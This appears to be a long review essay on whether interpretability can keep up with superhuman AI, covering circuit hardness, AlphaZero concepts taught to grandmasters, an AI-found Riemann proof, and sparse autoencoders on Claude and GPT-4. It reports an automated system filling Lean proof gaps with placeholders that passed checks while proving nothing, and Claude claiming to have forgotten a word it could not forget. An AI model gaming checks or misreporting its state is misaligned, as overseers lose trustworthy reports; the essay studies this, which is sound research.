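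The tasks in the lower half of the table are much easier. One example is finding a working circuit and one indispensable neuron. If a network's neurons are switched off one by one until none are left, the behaviour is present at the start and gone by the end, so at some step switching off a single neuron must break it. A researcher can find such a step by testing the halfway point, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. For a million neurons, this takes about twenty tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

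Worst-case hardness means no fast method works for every network. A fast method might still work for most networks, or for the kind that training produces. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies plan good routes every day. Adolfi and colleagues chose to study the worst case because little is known about the structure of trained networks. They accept that this structure might make circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Even so, they write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

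One common method removes components one at a time, as long as the behaviour survives. This can miss a smaller circuit that works, as a simplified version of an example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows. Suppose three components pass on the values B, A and A, each 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The two As cancel, so the output always equals B. Removing any one component changes the output, so the method stops with all three in place. Removing both As at once would have left a correct circuit with one component.

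Hadad and colleagues also tried in practice to find circuits guaranteed to stay close to the full network across a continuous range of inputs around given images. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual method, which checks sample inputs, took about a quarter of a second per circuit, but only 46.5% of the circuits stayed close across the whole range. All the circuits found with a formal verifier did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, with about 19 components on average instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find.

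Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest possible circuits includes an NP-complete step, which modern solvers can often handle efficiently. In some runs, the search confirmed that a circuit a simpler method had found was already as small as possible. Worst-case hardness therefore did not prevent useful results, but guarantees made the work more than 10,000 times slower on small networks. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. This is some evidence for the lag claim where people demand guarantees, although they expect verifiers to keep improving.

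### Processes without shortcuts and skills without rules

A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. By contrast, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following the moon day by day. According to Cheng's summary, Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of irreducibility, argues that requiring machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. If capable networks are computationally irreducible, no summary of a network could replace running it.

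However, a process whose exact outcome is irreducible can still be predictable in other respects. If a program rearranges a deck of cards by an irreducible rule, nobody can know the order after a million steps without running the program, but anyone can predict that the deck will still contain four aces. Irreducibility also does not prevent researchers from running a network and inspecting every intermediate step. The argument is stronger against attempts to predict the consequences of a system's actions over months or years. This version of the argument is closer to Yudkowsky's point that people cannot judge a plan's consequences by inspecting it.

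Cheng makes a stronger claim, that the valuable capabilities of language models are the same as the unexplainable ones. The proof, by contradiction, supposes that someone could fully explain a language model, which Cheng takes to mean describing its behaviour on all inputs with a set of human-readable rules. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can describe everything a language model does, and that whatever it can do beyond an expert system must be unexplainable.

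The weak step in Cheng's argument is the appeal to history. The failure of expert systems shows only that people could not write down enough good rules by interviewing specialists. Such rules might still exist, and someone might be able to extract them from a network that had already learned the skill. A model's code and parameters already form a complete set of rules, as Suzuki and Wang point out, but one far too long to read. If "human-readable" means short enough to read, Cheng's conclusion becomes a less precise version of their theorem. Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model can do, some of its valuable abilities might still be easy to explain.

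Cheng anticipates part of this reply and argues that length is not the only obstacle. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook named Ding carves an ox perfectly but could never put the skill into rules. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed. Cheng argues that separate rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on one another. But the planets also pull on each other continuously, and a few equations describe their motion very well. And digital networks calculate with numbers of limited precision, so they are not truly continuous.

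Cheng also doubts that AI could supply the missing explanation. Cheng argues that a model could not fully explain itself, because Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself, and that a larger model would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It does not stop a system from containing its own description, and programmers have written many programs that print their own complete source code. People can also test a larger model's explanation by experiment without understanding the larger model.

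There is also some direct evidence that value and explanation need not conflict. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) built language models under constraints meant to keep them understandable, such as making each output depend on concepts that the user shares. They report that these models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and they call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". However, their approach starts from concepts the user already has, so it does not show whether this holds when a system's advantage comes from concepts that no user has yet.

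Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are useful for science and safety, and would focus interpretability on the most dangerous blind spots. For the rest, Cheng would rely on permission controls and other external limits, which work without anyone knowing what happens inside the model.

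## Chess ideas from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Proofs about every possible network don't settle what people can learn from one actual network that outplays them. Chess is a good place to study this because programs have beaten the best human players for decades, players have a long written record of their ideas, and a grandmaster can usually tell whether a plan is unfamiliar. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from a superhuman chess program and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. Their result bears directly on the comprehension claim.

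### Looking for what people do not already know

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, yet many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* by training probes for a broad range of human concepts. The journal version adds that many of these concepts became readable around the stage of training when the program's opening play developed fastest. A second method, which used no labels, also found patterns that people could interpret.

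This counts against the expectation that a machine's thoughts will be entirely alien. But McGrath and colleagues could not tell from their probes how much else the network represented. Schut and colleagues looked for those other representations.

AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is winning. Its search procedure uses those estimates to explore continuations and choose the line it rates best. To decide which layers of the network to examine, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through it, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from human games,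 so the extra directions arose inside the network. The count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it suggested which layers might contain new ones.

They then needed positions in which the choice of move depended on something difficult. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes how they generated 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions in which the finished program and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves. The finished program had probably learned whatever explained its choices in those positions late in training.

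For each position, the search supplied the line that AlphaZero chose and inferior lines that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explained the choice and that it corresponded to a direction *v* among the activations. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the activations *t* moves into the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ for those at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for the *v* with the smallest total size, adding up the absolute values of its entries, such that at every step

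*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the activations point along *v*, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the total small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, which makes it likelier that *v* captures a single idea. (Taken literally, the condition also allows a *v* made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to demand some margin between the two lines.)

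Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of standard strategic themes, the directions they found in layer 19 satisfied the condition on 92% of new examples. Steering AlphaZero along one of these directions helped it solve more puzzles on the matching theme, so the network used them when choosing moves.

### Two filters and what they discard

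Without labels, the method produces many candidate directions. Some are familiar ideas, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if AlphaZero could teach it to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program's moves on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on one concept could bring a student to a level that would otherwise take 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play.

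This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. It kept a concept if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match no matter how many directions were used. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original ones.

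The filters removed any concept that AlphaZero could not teach to a closely related network, so grandmasters never saw the concepts that the objection is about. The study can therefore show that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but not what share of them. The 97.6% of candidates that were discarded were not necessarily unlearnable, since many may have been familiar or trivial. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and a network may represent others in more complicated ways.

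"Novel" has a narrow meaning here too. The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, so an idea that players understand but rarely get to use could pass as novel. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex new concept may be closely related to several familiar ones.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

For each surviving concept, Schut and colleagues looked for positions where AlphaZero's plan fitted the concept's direction, and turned them into puzzles. They discarded positions whose solutions appear in published endgame tables, and positions where AlphaZero's assessment was unstable or did not hold up when it played the game out.

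The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Working at home, each spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to them, and two hours on a new set that illustrated the same concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each set. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose AlphaZero's move for the right reason.

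| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every grandmaster improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be above zero, but considerably less certain.

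The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. Some student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster spent an hour studying random AlphaZero positions before the second test. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have noticed that AlphaZero tends to play slow, counterintuitive moves and guessed accordingly. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely with elite players, who search for non-obvious moves anyway. Kramnik had also co-written the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style well. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty, although they were assigned to sets at random. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which seems right given that the study had four participants and about a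 hundred answers.

One puzzle shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. The grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better because of this weakness, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

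Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a weakness is an old idea. A chess writer argued in Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that grandmasters often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in such positions is mostly calculation. That would be a different obstacle from the one in the comprehension claim, because a person could understand every idea in the plan and still be unable to check all the variations that make it work.

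A clearer failure involved a concept about playing for space while a pawn down. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first set, but in the second set rejected a pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero allowed the reply because it evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The preprint suggests that players bring fixed priorities to a position, such as material and king safety, and that AlphaZero weighs these more freely. If so, people and the program share many of the same concepts but differ on when each one matters.

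The experimenters could not fully describe the concepts either. They roughly describe one as dynamic manoeuvres of pieces across the whole board, and they admit that it is unclear what two of their example puzzles have in common. To partly remedy this, they mapped how often each new concept occurred together with labelled ones. The concept in the bishop puzzle was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such links are weak explanations, because the map connected 29% of all possible pairs.

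The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, and became better at choosing moves. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI system is hiding something needs more than this. They have to know what an internal state means, which a better instinct for what the system will do next may not reveal. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try out moves and see AlphaZero's replies, a small step towards a dialogue in which a person learns a model's concepts.

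### Look-ahead in Leela and a blind spot in Go

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a network that can choose good moves without any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the network has learned to think ahead, rather than just applying a large collection of rules of thumb. The network keeps separate activations for every square of the board, and changing those for the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move it chose now. Some components carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

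Anyone who has played chess understands looking ahead, so here a very strong system uses a process that people recognise. However, Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their result does not show how much of Leela's ordinary play works this way. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines at once, but that this varied a great deal from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so finding the mechanism is not enough to predict which move the network will play.

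The evidence from Go is less encouraging. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan noted that nobody had learned any Go from the inside of a program. He pointed to the late endgame, the only part of Go that mathematicians have described satisfactorily. As far as he knew, nobody could say whether the networks had worked out its theory, and he could not tell whether researchers had failed to find out or had hardly tried. Schut and colleagues cite one later study of Go networks, but it relied on players' written comments, and so on ideas that people already had. Their own work did teach grandmasters chess ideas from inside a program, but they did not try their method on other games.

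In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The search revealed that KataGo overestimates the safety of its own stones when they form a ring, and can lose the whole ring as a result. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the technique and beat KataGo with it. The flaw is easy to explain to a beginner, but the team found it through play rather than by inspecting the network.

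This partly weakens the objection and partly supports it. One of the most important facts about KataGo was simple, so people can evidently understand some of what is inside a superhuman system. But nobody found that fact by looking inside KataGo, even though people would have understood it at once. Filan's point about neuroscience, that a familiar idea can be very hard to locate, applies here.

### Theorems that people can check but not yet explain

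In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised commentators with the 37th move of a game against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that mathematics may just have had its own Move 37. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Such results allow a test that chess does not, because the machine's output is itself an argument. They also separate checking a result, understanding its proof, and knowing how somebody thought of it, which used to come more or less together in mathematics.

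Checking the proof took about a day. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted it. Claude wrote one of those checkers, as Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports, but Lean's official checker and third-party programs also accepted the proof.

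This is a counterexample to the idea that people cannot judge what they could not have produced, because nobody had to follow the argument to establish that it is correct. But the method requires an exact statement of what the machine has to prove, and nobody can write such a statement in Lean for "this plan will harm no one".

Translation can go wrong even in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that one team then used an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean, and the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about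 the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI announced with it. In such a case, a successful Lean check is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

Understanding the Riemann proof will take much longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge published no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first gave the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

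So far, the obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof looks more like its length than alien concepts. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the number theory of the past 50 years in it, and that Terence Tao, on a first look, recognised much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search in chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and specialists have had only a couple of weeks with the code, so a new idea may still turn up. If the early impressions hold, the proof is another example of something that was too long for people to read but had parts they could understand.

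The Erdős result shows how quickly understanding can follow when an argument is short enough. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the disproof and put it into ordinary mathematical language. The model had used class field towers, a construction developed over about a century in a distant part of number theory. Experts still had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before others could absorb it, and Park concludes that it became knowledge only because a community with the right training existed to receive it. Tao wants mathematicians to put more weight on this work, so that a result is, in the words McBurnett quotes, "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give academic credit for good explanations as well as for new proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's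 Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that an argument which gives people no insight is not a proof at all. That dispute is about the word "proof" and doesn't change the fact that people know the Riemann hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why.

Even a perfectly clear version of the proof might not show how Claude found it, because a proof need not record the route that led to it. Alpöge says that he set the direction and that Claude proposed the decisive chain of "theta lifts", as Huxiu reports. He also says that Claude was far ahead of him by the end. His account doesn't explain why Claude thought of theta lifts. Researchers would have to study Claude's activations to learn that.

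Researchers have managed something similar on a tiny scale. Park recounts how they took apart a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Without being told how, the network had learned to add such numbers by using Fourier transforms to turn them into rotations around a circle. The researchers could decipher this because they already knew Fourier transforms and recognised them in the activations. If the network had used mathematics that nobody knew, they would have had to invent it first.

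## Counting the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers who deciphered the modular-arithmetic network had one task to explain and one familiar idea to look for. A large language model represents an enormous number of ideas, and checking its neurons one by one does not produce a list of them because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features overlap and therefore share neurons. According to the growth claim, this overlap gets worse as models become more capable. In 2024 Anthropic applied a method for separating overlapping features to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and the results offer a way to test the growth claim.

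### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. Each number stood for a feature, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, and was zero when that feature was absent.

Suppose a network represents three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional plane, so that its activations are a point on that plane. When only A is present, at strength 1, the point lies one unit along A's direction. The network reads each feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. The reading for A is 1, but B and C both read −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, although neither is present. Researchers call this false signal interference. Here a ReLU removes it because both false readings are negative.

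| Features present | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly for one feature at a time and fails when features coincide. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, they coincide in more than half of those cases. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same pattern. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

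Language models have thousands of dimensions and far more room. A space with *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Suppose two directions count as nearly perpendicular if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −*ε* and *ε*. A standard argument, which picks directions at random, shows that a space has room for at least

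*e*^(*ε*²*d*/4)

of them. If *ε* is 0.1, which allows an error of about six degrees, 4,000 dimensions hold at least 22,000 such directions and 8,000 dimensions hold at least 485 million. Doubling the dimensions squares the number.

The formula gives a network's capacity, which the network may not fill. But Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks behave like noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, researchers could try to recover that larger network.

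### Rewriting activations from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this recovery. It learns a long list of directions, which researchers call a dictionary, and rewrites a model's activations *x* as a weighted sum of a few entries:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)*d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of entry *i*, *b* is a fixed starting point, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of entry *i* for this particular input. The autoencoder calculates each strength from the activations with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so a strength can be zero but never negative. Training adjusts the directions and the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

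‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second is a charge for every entry in use, in proportion to its strength, and the number *λ* sets how heavy the charge is. (Without the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the autoencoder could avoid the charge by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.)

The clock face shows why the penalty helps. When only B is present, the point lies 0.87 units to the right and 0.5 units down. A dictionary with one entry for "right" and one for "down" can reproduce the point exactly with a penalty of 1.37*λ*, while one with an entry for four o'clock can do so with a penalty of *λ*. Training therefore favours the directions in which the network stores its features, without anyone supplying labels.

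Despite this advantage over probes, the method has a limitation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can, without further assumptions, reliably separate two features that always occur together. In ordinary footage of the vault, "the diamond is safe" and "people will think the diamond is safe" always occur together, so a dictionary trained on that footage might give them a single entry.

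### What the dictionaries contained

By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had worked well only on small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries, on activations from halfway through the model. On an average token (a word or part of a word), fewer than 300 entries were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

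Many entries corresponded to things people have words for. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held this entry at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

Another entry responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on code in three programming languages that contained "rihgt", a misspelling of the variable "right", but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Steering confirmed that the model used this entry. Turning it up made Claude predict an error message for code that had no error. Turning it far down made Claude respond to code with a bug by predicting the output the code would have produced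 without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues also found entries related to flattery, secrecy and biding one's time. In one test they asked Claude to forget a word, and it said it had forgotten it, although a model of this kind cannot do that. An entry for inner conflict was active just before the claim. When the researchers strengthened that entry, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They warn against reading much into the existence of such entries, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal even if it never betrays anyone.

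These results are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectation that a language model's thoughts would be extremely alien. But Templeton and colleagues chose the most striking examples for their clarity, and they compared randomly chosen entries with randomly chosen neurons, which is a weak test. They showed that when a well-understood entry was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present. They had no rigorous way to measure whether the entry was active every time the concept was present, which anyone using an entry to detect deception would need to know.

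### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and dozens of streets in many areas. In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To learn what decides whether a concept gets an entry, the researchers took between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common names nearly always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency that separated them was similar in all four categories and depended on how many entries were in use. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency per token was slightly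 below one divided by the number of live entries.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Live entries | A concept has about an even chance if it occurs once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of its entries were again dead, it would need almost three billion in total. The training data would also have to grow, because an autoencoder must presumably see a concept some minimum number of times to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data, so if both grow 83-fold, compute grows about 7,000-fold. For a concept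 ten times rarer, it grows another hundredfold.

The extrapolation goes well beyond the measurements and could be too pessimistic. A concept without its own entry may still be identifiable from a combination of others. Entries for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the extra entries in a large dictionary represent finer distinctions. San Francisco had one entry in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, and an overseer may not need all eleven.

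Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with 2024 methods would take more computing power than training Claude had taken. As in ARC's version of the lag claim, the obstacle is computing power, and more efficient methods would reduce the amount needed. Within weeks, OpenAI reported one such improvement, a way of training dictionaries that left only 7% of entries dead.

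The link with rarity also matters for the comprehension claim, because all of these frequencies come from text that people wrote. A concept that no person has ever had does not occur in that text, so a dictionary trained on the text might never include the concept, even if a superhuman system relied on it heavily. Researchers could instead train the dictionary on activations recorded while the system did its own work. The dictionary would then have an entry for the concept, but researchers might not be able to name it.

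### What GPT-4 loses in the rewriting

The OpenAI work measures more directly how much a dictionary leaves out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. They kept a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing each active entry. They then replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how well the model predicted text.

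It predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Another common measure compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero, and the same dictionary scored 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues consider the second figure misleading, because zeroing the layer does so much harm that even a poor explanation scores well.

The 10% figure raises the worry that the dictionary might mainly explain the abilities GPT-4 shares with a much weaker model, and miss those that came from the last nine-tenths of the computing power. The experiment does not establish this, since many small errors spread across all of GPT-4's abilities could reduce performance just as much. The difference matters to anyone who wants to understand a system because of what it can do that its predecessors could not.

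### Does the overlap get worse with size?

Gao and colleagues also provide some direct evidence for the growth claim. They trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design, allowing 32 active entries each time. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and each enlargement of the dictionary brought a smaller improvement.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides contrary evidence. It covers four families of open models with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. At its output end, a language model stores one direction for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of directions in at most a few thousand dimensions. The models were therefore heavily in superposition, but the overlap between directions fell as the models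 grew. The average squared overlap between two directions was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as expected geometrically when a network spreads its directions out well. A model with four times the width therefore has about a quarter of the average interference between two tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why bigger models predict text better.

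The two findings are compatible. Each active feature adds interference of about 1/*m* to the reading of every other feature, so *k* active features add about *k*/*m*. If *k* grows more slowly than the width as models get larger, their features become easier to separate. If *k* grows faster, the growth claim is right about superposition. Gao and colleagues held the number of active entries at 32 for every model, so their larger models may have done worse only because 32 was too few. Liu and colleagues measured tokens, whose number does not rise with model size, while the number of abstract concepts very likely does. Neither team measured how *k* changes with model size, which would settle the matter.

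There is also a commercial reason to expect more superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately encourage it so that smaller models match larger ones. This would save companies money on computing but make their models harder to interpret.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

Counting features makes sense only if there is a definite set of features to count. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the random starting values. They paired each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary with its best match in the other's, and called the entry shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction.

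For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each shared 30% of their entries. For a much smaller model and dictionary, the share was 42%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. The entries without a counterpart were often understandable, so any single dictionary misses features that another would have found.

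The dictionaries became more alike with longer training and less alike as they were made larger. An older type of autoencoder, similar to the one Anthropic used on Sonnet, gave more consistent results, so the 30% figure may not carry over to Claude. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but should not be treated as the list of features the model really uses. On this view, San Francisco can reasonably have one entry or eleven. If an auditor finds no entry for a dangerous idea, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the idea. A dictionary can still be good evidence that an idea is present, particularly if steering with the entry changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

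Larger dictionaries may not capture everything either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reproduce. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller dictionaries mostly do badly on the same passages. This would be surprising if the remainder consisted only of rare concepts that a bigger dictionary would capture, and they suspect that part of it is different in kind from the rest. The OpenAI team likewise found that its measurements fitted best if it assumed some error would remain however large the dictionary became. Some of this error may be noise, which needs no explanation, or it may be information that the model stores in a form other than a sum of directions.

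### A quarter of the prompts

Even a complete dictionary would only list a model's features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced its neurons with 30 million learned features and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They kept the model's original attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another. They then drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and, ultimately, the answer. They removed the weaker connections and manually grouped similar features.

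When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct path to the answer. To check the route through Texas on the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model had to write a line of verse that rhymed with "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the line, features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active.

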